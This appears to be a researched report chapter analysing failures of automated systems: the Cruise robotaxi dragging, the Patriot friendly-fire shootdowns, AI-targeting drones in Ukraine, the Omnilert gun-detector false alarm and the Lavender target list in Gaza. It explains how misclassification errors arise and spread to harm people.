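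Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) reports that she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in July 2023 and that a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Authorities said she had been streaming a television show. Her lawyers said the show was playing on a phone on the passenger seat while she was looking at a work messaging program on another phone. They also argued that Uber should share the blame, partly because it had put her in the car without a second employee.

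### How the Cruise car misjudged a collision

On 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi hit a woman in San Francisco, stopped, and then drove on with her trapped underneath. The car belonged to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, and had nobody on board. Cruise (2024) released two reports it had commissioned. One, by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, covers the company's dealings with regulators. The other is a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent, with many passages blacked out. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, by the safety engineer Koopman (2024), reconstructs the events from the same two reports and is more critical of the car's design.

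The woman was crossing against the signal. She walked through the Cruise car's lane and stopped in the next one because oncoming traffic blocked her way. A human-driven Nissan hit her there at about 22 mph without braking and threw her into the path of the Cruise car, which hit her at 18.6 mph. Its left front wheel ran over her. The car stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact and started moving again about a twentieth of a second later. It dragged her about 6 metres, at up to 7.7 mph, and left her with severe injuries.

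Cruise's software correctly tracked the woman as a pedestrian for about 35 seconds before the Nissan hit her. It predicted paths for her and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision, but it checked only whether either path would cross the Cruise car's. As she tumbled over the Nissan's bonnet and roof, the software began to lose track of her. It last labelled her a pedestrian 0.3 seconds before the Cruise car hit her.

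The car braked anyway, because the software had detected that something was in the space ahead. This fallback did not need to identify the object, and Cruise's software treated such objects as possible people. But the brake command came only a quarter of a second before impact, and the car had slowed by just 0.5 mph when it hit her.

Exponent and Koopman disagree about whether the car could have avoided her. Exponent calculated that it had to start braking at least 0.78 seconds before impact, which was when she landed in its lane. A car that reacted only to her landing would have had no time to recognise her before braking. Koopman emphasises that braking at that moment would have prevented the impact, and that the car sped up slightly instead.

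Exponent goes further and says that the collision may have been unavoidable even if the software had reacted when the Nissan hit her. This is hard to reconcile with its timeline, which puts the Nissan's collision 2.9 seconds before the Cruise car's. That left about two seconds to recognise the danger and start braking. Exponent's claim that a typical human driver would probably have hit her too is more plausible, since people take two to three seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night.

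Koopman also criticises the car's behaviour before either collision. While the woman was walking across its lane, the car accelerated from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph because its software predicted that she would be out of the way when it arrived. The prediction was correct, but California's traffic code requires drivers to slow down or otherwise take care when they approach someone in a crosswalk, and the higher speed left the car less time to respond to what happened next.

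### A safe manoeuvre with a person under the car

After a collision, Cruise's software estimated how severe it was and chose a response, based partly on which side of the car had been hit. The software worked out the side from its record of where nearby objects had been just before the impact. At that moment, the woman was so close to the car that its laser scanners detected only one raised leg, bent out towards the next lane. The software placed her beside the car and registered a side impact.

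The car would have made an emergency stop after a frontal collision, but its software had classified this one as a side impact. It therefore responded less severely, with what Cruise called an "outermost lane stop", which moves the car out of active traffic. This was meant to bring the car to what the industry calls a minimal risk condition. Koopman points out that the term means only that the car has come to a stable stop, and the risk need not be minimal. Pulling over can protect passengers and other drivers after a minor side collision, but it was the wrong response with someone under the wheels.

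The car was already in the outermost lane, so it should not have had to move. But its map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the software did not classify the car's position as an acceptable stopping place. The car would probably have stayed where it was if the software had located the impact correctly or the map had been correct.

Exponent rules out the software's unsteady labelling of the woman as a cause of this second movement. The software chose its response as though any object that was not a vehicle might be a person, so the label made no difference. The software had her position wrong. A better pedestrian classifier alone would not have corrected that error, but better tracking or a sensor with a view under the car might have.

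The car eventually stopped because its software detected a mismatch in the rotation of its wheels. The woman's body resisted the car's motion, a front wheel spun, and the traction control system intervened 3.8 seconds after the impact. Two seconds later the software found the mismatch and began to stop the car, which came to rest 8.8 seconds after the impact. If the software had not detected the mismatch, the car could have dragged her for up to 30 metres. Her feet and lower legs were visible to a camera on the left side throughout. The software detected her legs briefly but did not classify or track them.

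Cruise's remote operators in Arizona connected to the car within about five seconds, when it was already pulling over. Koopman argues that the car should have needed their permission to move, since it had recently tracked a pedestrian who was probably hit and then disappeared from its data. Exponent accepts that an attentive human driver would have known something had happened and would have checked before driving on.

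Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the crash. Koopman takes this as evidence that companies need to look for what he calls functional insufficiencies, where a system works as built but cannot handle a situation it encounters. Testing each component against its specification would not have revealed the insufficiency in this case.

### The recall and the penalties

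In November 2023, Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles. According to the recall notice, as quoted by NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, a car might pull over when it should stay still, for example after hitting a pedestrian "positioned low on the ground". The same blind area might hide a small child standing close to the bumper. NHTSA was also examining how Cruise's cars behaved around pedestrians more generally, after two crash reports and two public reports of cars encroaching on people in crosswalks.

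The financial penalties were for what Cruise told the authorities about the crash. More than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before the company briefed officials on 3 October. According to Quinn Emanuel, staff intended to rely on the full video to show what had happened, but internet problems prevented or may have prevented several agencies from seeing it properly, and nobody pointed out the dragging. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permit three weeks later.

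Quinn Emanuel concluded that the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead regulators. Cruise later accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation. It agreed to pay $500,000 under a deferred prosecution agreement, which postpones prosecution while the company meets set conditions, according to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California. A separate consent order with NHTSA required a $1.5 million civil penalty, and Cruise amended four earlier crash reports. California's Public Utilities Commission fined it $112,500, according to Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash*.

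### The South Korean packing plant

In the Uber and Cruise cases, investigators could check the timing of the software's output. There is much less evidence about a death in November 2023 at a vegetable packing plant in Goseong, South Korea. A robot that lifted boxes of bell peppers onto pallets pressed a man in his forties against a conveyor belt, and he died of head and chest injuries. He worked for a robotics company and had come to check the machine.

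The robot had apparently malfunctioned and identified the man as a box, according to police cited in a Yonhap news agency report that The Korea Times (2023) relayed. Two days after the death, the police were more cautious, saying early evidence pointed more to human error than to a problem with the machine, according to Quartz's *An industrial robot crushed a worker to death*, an Associated Press report. They were still investigating whether the robot was defective or badly designed.

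SunStar also reported, citing an unnamed police official, that the robot's sensors were designed to identify boxes and that security video indicated the man had approached it holding a box, which probably triggered it. If so, the sensors may have correctly identified the box the robot reached for. The failure would then be a specification error, because the robot could move its arm without first checking whether a person was within reach.

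If the sensors instead responded to the man's body, the robot detected a box that wasn't there, as Yonhap's account implies. NBC Chicago quoted a remark that the machine "wasn't an advanced, artificial intelligence-powered robot". This makes it less likely that the software compared people with boxes in any sophisticated way, but it doesn't show what triggered the arm. All of these accounts date from the first days of the investigation, and they provide only weak evidence that the robot mistook the man for a box, though there is good evidence that it killed him while he was inspecting it.

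Whichever account is right, cutting the robot's power before he went near it, as Layne recommends, would have protected him.

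## How autonomous weapons hit the wrong people

An autonomous weapon destroys whatever its software selects, whereas a robot that lifts boxes kills only if a person is where a box should be. The safety of everyone near the weapon therefore depends on how its software selects targets.

### How a weapon selects a target

Before launch, operators give the weapon a description of the target and an area to search. The description may be a signature (a set of measurable properties such as speed, height and direction of flight) or an object class that software has learned from pictures. The New York Times report *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (Kramer, 2026) gives "river", "military truck" and "person" as examples of classes.

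Within the search area, the software compares each object it detects with the description and gives it a match score. If the score exceeds the threshold, the weapon attacks.

The risk of a wrong match depends as much on the size of the search area as on the software's accuracy. Suppose a drone's software mistakes one in every 10,000 harmless objects for its target. In a depot with 50 harmless objects, the chance of a wrong match is about 0.5%. In a town with 20,000, the software will make two wrong matches on average, and the chance of at least one is about 86%. A drone that attacks the first match may never reach the real target, and if that target has left the area, any match is wrong.

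Air-defence systems mostly apply written rules to radar tracks, while the newer attack drones sort objects into classes learned from images. The two kinds of software fail in different ways.

| | Rule-based air defence | Image-trained drone |
|---|---|---|
| What the software examines | Speed, height and heading of a radar track, and any friendly signal | Camera images |
| Where the criteria come from | Engineers write them | Training derives them from example images |
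| Likely cause of a wrong match | Criteria broad enough to fit a friendly aircraft | A scene unlike the training images |
| What investigators can check later | Whether the track met each criterion | The list of classes and the scores on test images |

When a weapon identifies targets by written rules, investigators can find the exact criterion that made it mistake a friendly aircraft for a target, but they can rarely do this for a trained network. *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016), a study by UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, notes that even the people running such a network do not fully understand the logic it has learned.

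Image recognition was introduced gradually in the war in Ukraine. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* dates its appearance in Russia's Lancet-3 drone to the second half of 2023 and the first Ukrainian demonstrations to March 2024. In most of these drones, the software only steers the drone towards a target a pilot has already chosen. The best-documented shootdowns of the wrong people happened twenty years earlier and involved written rules rather than image recognition.

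### The Tornado that matched a missile's description

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, a few days into the Iraq war, a US Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning to its base in Kuwait, instantly killing the pilot and navigator. Patriot is a ground-based system that shoots down aircraft and missiles, and the battery's crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry.

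Patriot's software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar transmissions and would have threatened the battery itself. The software recognised hostile missiles by their flight profile and by the lack of a reply to an "identification friend or foe" (IFF) query, a radio signal that prompts a friendly aircraft to send back a code. The error was in the specification of the flight criteria, which were very broad because engineers had based them on the many anti-radiation missiles available around the world. The Tornado met these criteria as it began its descent towards the base. The inquiry concluded that they should have been much tighter and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have.

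The battery queried the Tornado's encrypted IFF and got no answer. Ground crew had checked the system before engine start, and the navigator had checked the switches in flight, but investigators found no firm evidence that it replied to any query during the mission. They thought the most likely cause was a failed power supply, which might not have triggered a warning in the cockpit. The crew could follow the airspace procedures for aircraft without working IFF only if they knew about the fault. The battery could also have used an unencrypted code shared by all coalition aircraft, but nobody had loaded the codes. If the Tornado's IFF had lost all power, it would probably not have answered that query either.

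The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide. Army training had taught them to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, but had not focused on recognising false alarms. If they had waited, the Tornado's flight path would have changed and the software would probably have reclassified it. But waiting would have been wrong if the target had been a real anti-radiation missile, and the crew could not tell whether it was. They also had little outside information. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they reached headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery.

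The British inquiry listed eight contributing factors, and the first five concerned Patriot's criteria, rules, training, communications and IFF procedures. US Central Command emphasized the aircraft's role more. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (American Forces Press Service, 2004) reports that officials attributed the misidentification to the aircraft's failed IFF, found no negligence by the Patriot crew and disciplined nobody.

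A working encrypted IFF would have saved the Tornado, but the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, noted that this form of IFF had already performed poorly in many training exercises. Such failures were therefore foreseeable. Software that treats a missing IFF reply as evidence of an enemy endangers any friendly aircraft with a broken transmitter. The British explanation is more useful for preventing another death because it covers how the software responds when IFF fails.

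### A missile track with no missile

In April 2003, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports that Central Command concluded that operators at two batteries and a command centre had mistaken the jet for an incoming Iraqi missile.

*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) gives a different account. Hawley is an engineering psychologist who worked on Patriot for decades and led the US Army's work on operator vigilance after the shootdowns. Patriot has a semi-automatic mode, in which it cannot fire until an operator authorises the attack, and an automatic mode, in which it fires unless an operator stops it. After the loss of the Tornado, commanders put the launchers on standby. The system could then stay in automatic mode without firing, and commanders would get a second look at each target.

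Radar interference then produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The officer in charge at the battalion ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," meaning only to prepare them. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired as soon as it left standby. The interceptor switched on its seeker near the expected target. With no missile there, it homed in on the F/A-18, which was nearby.

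According to Central Command, people mistook a real aircraft for a missile, an error that tighter criteria for telling jets from missiles might have prevented. According to Hawley, the radar registered an object that did not exist, and the seeker then picked out the nearest real one. Preventing that would have required better rejection of interference, or a seeker that could recognise an aircraft and break off. Hawley's account is more detailed and explains why the missile launched when nobody intended to fire, but the Defense Science Board warned that the data were often insufficient to establish the exact causes of these incidents.

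According to the board's figures, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in 30 days, and Patriot engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. It also shot down friendly aircraft twice, or about once in every 20,000 sorties. Those two shootdowns made up 18% of its 11 engagements because enemy missiles were so rare compared with friendly flights. The radars of the coalition's roughly 60 Patriot units may have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a very rare error was likely to occur.

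Hawley traces the problem to the origin of Patriot's automatic mode. Engineers had adapted its logic from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s built to intercept nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Few friendly objects would have been there during a nuclear attack, and the military would tolerate far more risk. Patriot works at lower altitudes, among friendly jets. When the army first fielded it in the 1980s, it told crews not to use automatic mode. This changed after the 1991 Gulf War, in which Patriot first engaged Iraqi Scud missiles. The Scuds came too fast for people to manage each shot.

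Patriot training had also shifted toward ballistic missiles. An army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) said that 12 years of this focus had weakened some of the skills officers needed to track aircraft.

An army board recommended reprimanding the officer who gave the order, because he had not aborted the interceptor in flight. Hawley thought this was unfair, since the crews had done what the army trained them to do. He argues that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated. The army later increased oversight of engagement decisions and taught crews to question the software's classifications, though Hawley thinks the training is still too short.

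### The strike in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone exploded near a gas station in Zaporizhzhia, a city in south-eastern Ukraine. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student; Oleksii Svirin, 41; and Roman Karpii, 48, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026). Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at CSIS, told Kramer that the attack would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with a self-targeting system killing civilians.

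The drone was a Molniya, which looks like a model aeroplane. Kramer's account of its flight comes from Ukrainian military officials, drone experts and the forensic team that examined wreckage from this attack and others in the city. They said operators had programmed the drone to fly to a particular gas station. Once it was close, its software was to choose the exact target, most likely propane tanks. The drone crashed into a wall before it reached the station, and The Insider reports that it had failed to fly around a nearby building.

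Some evidence suggests that the drone had no pilot and chose its own target. The drones that investigators recovered in Zaporizhzhia had cameras but no antennas. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of Kramer's report, adds that the fatal drone was flying in a group of about six and that none of them was transmitting radio signals. An operator could not have been watching by radio. But a missing antenna does not prove that software chose the target, because some pilots control drones through a fibre-optic cable and other drones fly to fixed coordinates without a pilot.

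Investigators also found an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a computer the size of a small circuit board. It costs a few hundred dollars, and engineers use it for robotics and image recognition. Reporters photographed the modules in two drones that had not exploded, and Nvidia confirmed that the modules were Jetson Orins. The company said that it does not sell them in Russia but that resellers make them widely available. With this module, the drones could run image recognition, but they may have used it only for navigation, by matching the ground below to stored pictures.

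The strongest evidence comes from the drone's computer. Its data were not encrypted, and Ukrainian officials said they could read the terrain images used for navigation and the code listing the types of object the drone had been trained to recognise and attack, including propane tanks. A drone that only followed a map would not need such a list. However, Nvidia confirmed only the hardware, and the description of the code comes from Ukraine, which is at war with Russia.

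It is also unclear how much of this evidence came from the drone that killed the three people. According to Meduza's summary, officials read the computer of the drone that struck the city, while The Insider says that experts found the modules in the wreckage of other drones. Meduza also notes that the fatal drone's wreckage does not appear in the New York Times report. The evidence makes a good case that Russia was testing self-targeting drones in Zaporizhzhia. The fatal drone was probably choosing its own target, but that conclusion depends partly on its resemblance to the others.

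The drone failed to navigate around an obstacle, and the people who programmed it had chosen a civilian site and a civilian class of object as targets. None of the accounts suggests that the software mistook a person for a target, so a better classifier would not have protected the three victims. If the drone had flown perfectly, it would have detonated beside propane tanks at a gas station, which could have killed more people.

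The choice of target seems to have been deliberate. Local air-defence officials told Kramer that Russia had tested the drones on fuel pumps, propane tanks and military recruitment centres, but they did not know why. Ukraine says these tests began in May.

Whether the drone used in the strike counts as autonomous depends on the definition. The tanks at one chosen gas station could arguably count as a specific group of targets, which would make the drone semi-autonomous under the US directive, even though nobody could see what it was approaching or call it off.

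Vadym Kushnikov, a drone expert at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, described it as "a preprogrammed tool trained in virtual reality to track specific objects." If he is right about the training, the real streets may have looked different from the simulated ones used to train the software. No published evidence connects such a difference to the crash.

### Chasiv Yar and Libya

In June 2026, Ukrainian drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy told New Scientist about an attack two years earlier in which software apparently chose people as targets. According to his account, relayed in Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026), Ukraine sent ten quadcopters to the front line near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar in what their developers called "Terminator mode". The drones had no connection to an operator and sent back no video. "Everything it sees will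 be killed," Kokhanovskyy said. People later flew piloted drones over the area and concluded that the attack had hit "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

The account depends on one drone maker, Kokhanovskyy, who has a stake in the rules. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) reports that Ukraine currently forbids fully autonomous targeting in the final stage of an attack, and that he wants this to change. The Ukrainian government has not confirmed the test, according to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026).

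Even if the test happened as he described, nobody can say how well the software identified its victims. The later flights may have shown that two people were dead and wearing uniforms, but not whether they were wounded or trying to surrender when the drones struck. There is no record of what else the drones detected. If the software attacked everything it recognised as a person or a vehicle, it did little to tell fighters from civilians, and any protection for civilians came from the choice of search area. Near the front, where a high proportion of people are soldiers, even an indiscriminate weapon would seem accurate.

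Ukraine is still testing systems that select targets on their own. Meduza reported that Mykhailo Fedorov, the country's former defence minister, said Ukrainian forces were trying them out in Russian-occupied Crimea. Meduza knew of no reported deaths.

The evidence from Libya is weaker. In March 2021 a UN panel of experts reported that forces allied with the Libyan government had used drones and other weapons, including the Turkish-made Kargu-2, to pursue retreating fighters in 2020. The panel described the Kargu-2 as able to attack without a data link to its operator. It did not identify anyone whom a Kargu-2 had killed on its own, or show that the drones had operated autonomously in any particular attack, although many news stories took the report to mean that a drone had killed people autonomously. The manufacturer, STM, said that an operator had to approve each strike. The Kargu-2 may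 have killed someone autonomously in Libya, but no public evidence proves it.

### How one error repeats across a fleet

A rapid-firing weapon that malfunctions can kill people before anyone can stop it. In October 2007, an Oerlikon anti-aircraft gun fired out of control during an exercise at Lohatla in South Africa, killing nine soldiers and injuring more than a dozen. A computer could aim the gun, and early press reports raised the possibility of a software error. A military inquiry later blamed a mechanical failure, but the cause remains in dispute. There is no good evidence that software identified the soldiers as targets.

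Paul Scharre, an American defence analyst, argued in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016) that the damage from such a failure depends on how much the weapon can do before a person regains control. An autonomous weapon might keep attacking the wrong targets until it runs out of ammunition. An operator who has to choose each target has a chance to notice a mistake before repeating it. Scharre was more concerned that other weapons of the same type could share the flaw and fail at the same time.

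Copies of the same software, given the same input, will normally make the same mistake. Human errors usually vary more. A tired soldier may misread a shape in the dark that the next soldier sees correctly.

Suppose an army launches 1,000 drones at once, each with a 0.1% chance of attacking the wrong target. If the errors are independent, one drone will attack the wrong target on average, and the chance that more than ten do is about one in 100 million. Now suppose instead that each launch has a 0.1% chance of meeting some condition, such as fresh snow, that makes every drone misidentify its target. The average is still one wrong attack per launch, but 999 launches in 1,000 would produce none and the other would produce 1,000.

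Patriot shows a milder version of this risk. Its overly broad criteria for identifying missiles were part of its programming, so any battery with the same settings could have misclassified a descending aircraft with broken IFF. The US Air Force intervened only after the second shootdown, when it barred the batteries from firing without its permission, even in self-defence. They launched no more missiles in that war. Commanders could not intervene like this with a swarm of the kind Kokhanovskyy described, because nobody could contact the drones after launch.

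Shared software also makes errors easier to correct. Cruise corrected its whole driverless fleet with one recall, whereas an army cannot correct a thousand soldiers' habits all at once. But someone first has to discover the error, and the update then has to reach the weapons. Drones without antennas cannot receive a correction in flight, and they may leave too little evidence to show what went wrong.

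Several people can also make the same mistake. Central Command concluded that operators in three places had mistaken the F/A-18 for a missile. Adding people helps less when they all rely on the same radar picture or the same training.

According to the UNIDIR study, careful engineering may not prevent such failures. The study relies on "normal accident theory", which holds that serious accidents are inevitable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. In a tightly coupled system, one part directly affects the next, with no slack for anyone to correct a fault. The study predicts that many autonomous weapons will have both properties. Weapons from opposing sides could also react to each other in ways nobody planned, much as trading programs have caused sudden crashes in financial markets. Scharre has called this possibility a "flash war".

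A rival view, high reliability theory, holds that good organisation can make very dangerous technology extremely safe. Its supporters point to aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which have fewer accidents than expected. The UNIDIR study argues that this success is unlikely to transfer to autonomous weapons, because an enemy tries to confuse them and a commander may value radio silence more than the ability to stop a weapon. The study's evidence comes mostly from nuclear plants, spacecraft and aviation, since there were few autonomous weapons to study in 2016. It gives good reasons to expect accidents but no basis for estimating how many.

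It warns that extra safeguards can cause accidents, because they interact with the rest of the system in ways operators do not expect. The F/A-18 case closely fits this warning. Commanders had put Patriot's launchers on standby to prevent another mistaken shot, and as a result, an order that would otherwise have only prepared the launchers caused one to fire.

### Whether guided weapons can spare people

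Kramer also reports that some experts think the law should eventually require more AI in weapons, because software can examine a target before striking, even if it sometimes makes mistakes. An unguided bomb or an ordinary artillery shell falls on whatever is there, so if a bus stops next to a targeted bridge while a shell is in the air, no one can stop the shell.

This is a serious argument, but it combines the ability to hit a target with the ability to choose the right one. Better guidance improves only the first. Suppose each unguided shell has a 5% chance of killing a civilian, so 100 shells would lead to five such incidents on average. A guided weapon might have a 1% chance of killing a civilian by missing and another 1% chance by selecting the wrong target, or about two incidents per 100 weapons. If the second risk were 6%, the guided weapon would be more dangerous to civilians than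 the shell, even though it would nearly always hit what it had selected.

The number of attacks also matters. If the guided weapon with a 2% risk is so cheap and convenient that the army uses 300 of them instead of 100 shells, the expected number of incidents rises to six. Kramer reports no measured error rates for either kind of weapon, so these figures only illustrate what a comparison would need to include.

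Whether an autonomous weapon makes civilians safer also depends on what it replaces. It may be safer than an artillery barrage on a town but more dangerous than a drone whose pilot can see a child and turn away. Both comparisons matter in Ukraine because armies there use artillery, piloted drones and drones that fly to set coordinates. Rights groups and the Red Cross oppose AI weapons without a human in the loop, partly because such weapons may fail to distinguish civilians from combatants. States have discussed limits for years without agreeing on a binding treaty.

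The case for AI is strongest when the software can only cancel an attack. Suppose an officer aims a missile at a bridge, and the missile's camera aborts the strike if it detects people. If it detects people who aren't there, a missile is wasted. If it fails to detect someone, the missile continues to the bridge, as it would have without the camera. The software cannot choose a new target, so its mistakes would not add to the deaths unless they changed how people used the weapon.

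The UNIDIR study notes that people tend to take more risks when they believe a safeguard will protect them. An officer who would never have fired at a crowded bridge might do so expecting the missile to abort. The safeguard would then lose some of its benefit, and how much would depend on the orders as well as the software.

Greater precision protects civilians only when the intended target is lawful. In Zaporizhzhia, for example, a more accurate drone would have reached the propane tanks.

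## When automated screening marks people as threats

Software can get people killed without controlling a weapon. A screening system searches a large population, a set of records or a stream of camera images for threats and produces an alert or a list, which police officers, soldiers or other machines then act on.

### How an error travels from data to action

Suppose a man in a war zone buys a second-hand phone that once belonged to a fighter. An intelligence database still links the phone to its old owner, so the data are wrong before any software processes them. A program scores everyone in the area on how closely they resemble known fighters, and the phone lifts the man's score just above the threshold for being labelled a threat.

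Next, his name goes on a list. The list may leave out the score and the reasons for it, so he looks the same as someone with a far higher score. Finally, a patrol goes to arrest him, having been told he is a fighter. This makes the soldiers more likely to think he is reaching for a gun when he reaches into his pocket.

When automated screening wrongly lists someone as a threat, the mistake lasts longer than a robot's misclassification, which the next camera frame may correct. The entry stays on the list until somebody removes it, and by then other people may have copied it. The correction has to reach all of them before they act on the wrong entry.

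Because real threats are usually rare, most alarms are false, and safety depends on the people who discard them.

### The bag of crisps in Baltimore County

On the evening of 20 October 2025, 16-year-old Taki Allen was eating a bag of crisps outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, after football practice. Police officers surrounded him with weapons drawn and ordered him to the ground, Government Technology reported. Omnilert, a program that searches images from the school system's cameras for guns, had flagged him.

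Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives the official timeline.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 pm | Omnilert sends an alert for review |
| 7:05 to 7:06 pm | Three safety officials review the alert and cancel it |
| 7:17 pm | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct |
| 7:23 pm | The first officer arrives, looking for a suspicious person with a weapon |

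The human check worked, and the three reviewers took about two minutes to decide that there was no gun. They were the school system's head of school safety, a safety manager, and a liaison official with the county police. Under the official procedure, the police would have heard nothing more, because only the central safety office was supposed to call them. Principals received alerts and cancellations "for awareness purposes".

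The principal missed the cancellation on their phone, according to findings by Maryland's Inspector General for Education that The Baltimore Banner reported. The principal opened the alert from a text message, watched the video and paused it to enlarge the image. Anyone who did this on a phone could overlook the text cancelling the alert. The principal tried to reach the safety staff and contacted the police, and noticed the cancellation only after officers had cleared the school grounds.

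Fifteen people had received the notification, ten of them in the police department. But the officers who went to the school were responding to a phone call reporting a person with a weapon, although the camera image had shown only a possible gun. Officers doubted the alert, according to WMAR's *Body cam footage shows officers second guessing AI alert*.

School officials and Omnilert both said the system had worked as designed, though the company called the alert a false positive. This is a fair description of the software, since a low threshold suits an alert that only prompts a trained person to look at a picture. But the same alert also went to people who could send armed police, and for them the threshold was far too low. The inspector general recommended that the safety office review how many people receive alerts, and that staff use Omnilert's app so that everyone sees the alerts in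 the same format.

The investigators and the company disagree about what triggered the alert. A company spokesperson said the lighting on the bag and other problems with the image made it look like a gun. The inspector general concluded that the software had responded to the movement, position and angle of Allen's hand, which held an unidentified item near his hip. Allen, who saw the image, said it looked like a bag of crisps. The company's explanation would mean the error depended on an unusual reflection, but if the inspector general is right, a student holding a phone or a wallet at the same angle could trigger an alert too.

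Allen is Black, and his grandfather believes that racial bias played a part. The inspector general found no bias, reasoning that the software analyzes only a moving object and not a person's race or gender. That reasoning is weak, because a detector that has no information about race can still make more mistakes with some skin tones, for example if a dark object stands out less against a dark hand. Only a comparison of error rates between groups could rule this out, and the Banner does not mention one. Such a comparison would not show whether the principal would have called the police about white students, which the grandfather also asked.

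### How often gun detectors are wrong

Omnilert had sent thousands of alerts to Baltimore County's staff since the district bought it in 2023. According to the inspector general, fewer than 1% required staff to notify the police.

That figure is only a rough guide to the share of false positives, because an alert can be correct and still need no response, for example if the camera has seen a police officer's pistol. But it is consistent with the low base rate of guns in schools. The inspector general counted 9,500 cameras. If they produced 5,000 alerts in two years, each camera raised one about every four years on average. Guns were so much rarer than even these alerts that nearly all of the alerts were unnecessary.

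The 1% figure also leaves out false negatives, since nobody counts the guns that detectors miss. In January 2025 a student shot and killed a classmate in the cafeteria of Antioch High School, a Nashville school that also used Omnilert. The system did not detect the pistol, which school officials said was not visible enough to the cameras. One case is not enough to estimate a miss rate, but no camera can detect a gun in time if the person hides it until the last moment.

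False alarms continued after the Kenwood incident. A few weeks later, police searched Parkville High School, in the same county, while staff moved students. The police found no weapon, according to WMAR's *AI gun detection system prompts false alarm at Baltimore County high school*. In December 2025, a detector from a different company, ZeroEyes, flagged a student holding a clarinet at a Florida middle school. ZeroEyes employs people to check each image before it notifies a school, but they mistakenly passed this one on and the school locked down. At Kenwood, the reviewers had judged the image correctly, but their message did not get through.

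### Armed police robots

In July 2016, police in Dallas used a robot to kill Micah Johnson, who was believed to have shot dead five officers and was holding out in a parking garage. Officers fixed plastic explosive to a bomb-disposal robot, sent it close to him and detonated the charge (Carpenter, 2023, *Killer robots take on critics in a major showdown over policing*). People rather than software identified Johnson and decided to attack, so any mistake about the target would have been human. By the definitions in the US directive on autonomous weapons, the robot was a remotely operated platform.

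Writing in 2023, Carpenter found no other case of local US police killing someone with a robot. Later proposals also kept people in charge. In late 2022, San Francisco's police asked for permission to use robots to kill when lives were in imminent danger and no better option existed. The city's supervisors approved the policy in a first vote but sent it back to committee a week later, after public backlash. Oakland's police raised the idea of robots that fire shotgun rounds, then dropped it.

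Earlier in 2022 Axon, which makes Tasers, had announced a plan for Taser-armed drones in schools. It paused the plan within days, when most of its ethics board resigned. Axon said that a person would make every decision to use force. SWORD Defense Systems, which made a rifle for a four-legged robot, told Carpenter that the weapon was only for military customers and was "many, many years" away from police use, if police ever used it at all.

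These machines would be much more dangerous if they acted directly on alerts from a gun detector. At Kenwood High School, the reviewers took up to two minutes to cancel the alert, and an armed drone already in the building might have reached Allen before then.

### Lavender and the list of 37,000

The best-known allegations about automated screening in war concern Lavender, an Israeli system used in Gaza. In April 2024, six Israeli intelligence officers described it anonymously to Yuval Abraham, a journalist for the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and its Hebrew partner, Local Call.

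According to these officers, Lavender drew on surveillance data about most of Gaza's population and gave each person a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The software had learned the characteristics of known members and searched for them in everyone else. These characteristics included being in a messaging group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and moving house often. But people in a war zone change phones and addresses for many other reasons, so a pattern learned in peacetime may fit far more civilians once bombing starts.

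At one stage the system had identified 37,000 potential targets, as Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) also reports. The officers told Abraham that this number rose and fell with the threshold score the military set for counting someone as a militant.

The reported error rate of 10% comes from a check early in the war, when intelligence staff examined a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had marked and found that about 90% were affiliated with Hamas. The military then approved wide use of the list. If the 10% error rate applied to all 37,000 people marked, about 3,700 of them would have had no such affiliation. The true number could be higher or lower, because the military checked the sample against its own intelligence, which may contain some of the same mistakes, and because the error rate would change whenever the threshold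 for marking someone did.

The officers also said that Lavender sometimes wrongly marked police officers and civil defence workers whose communications resembled those of militants, as well as relatives of militants, people with the same name and nickname as a militant, and people using a phone that a militant had once owned. One source said that the training examples of militants included employees of the Hamas-run internal security ministry. If so, some of these errors were specification errors, because the software had correctly learned a category that was too broad.

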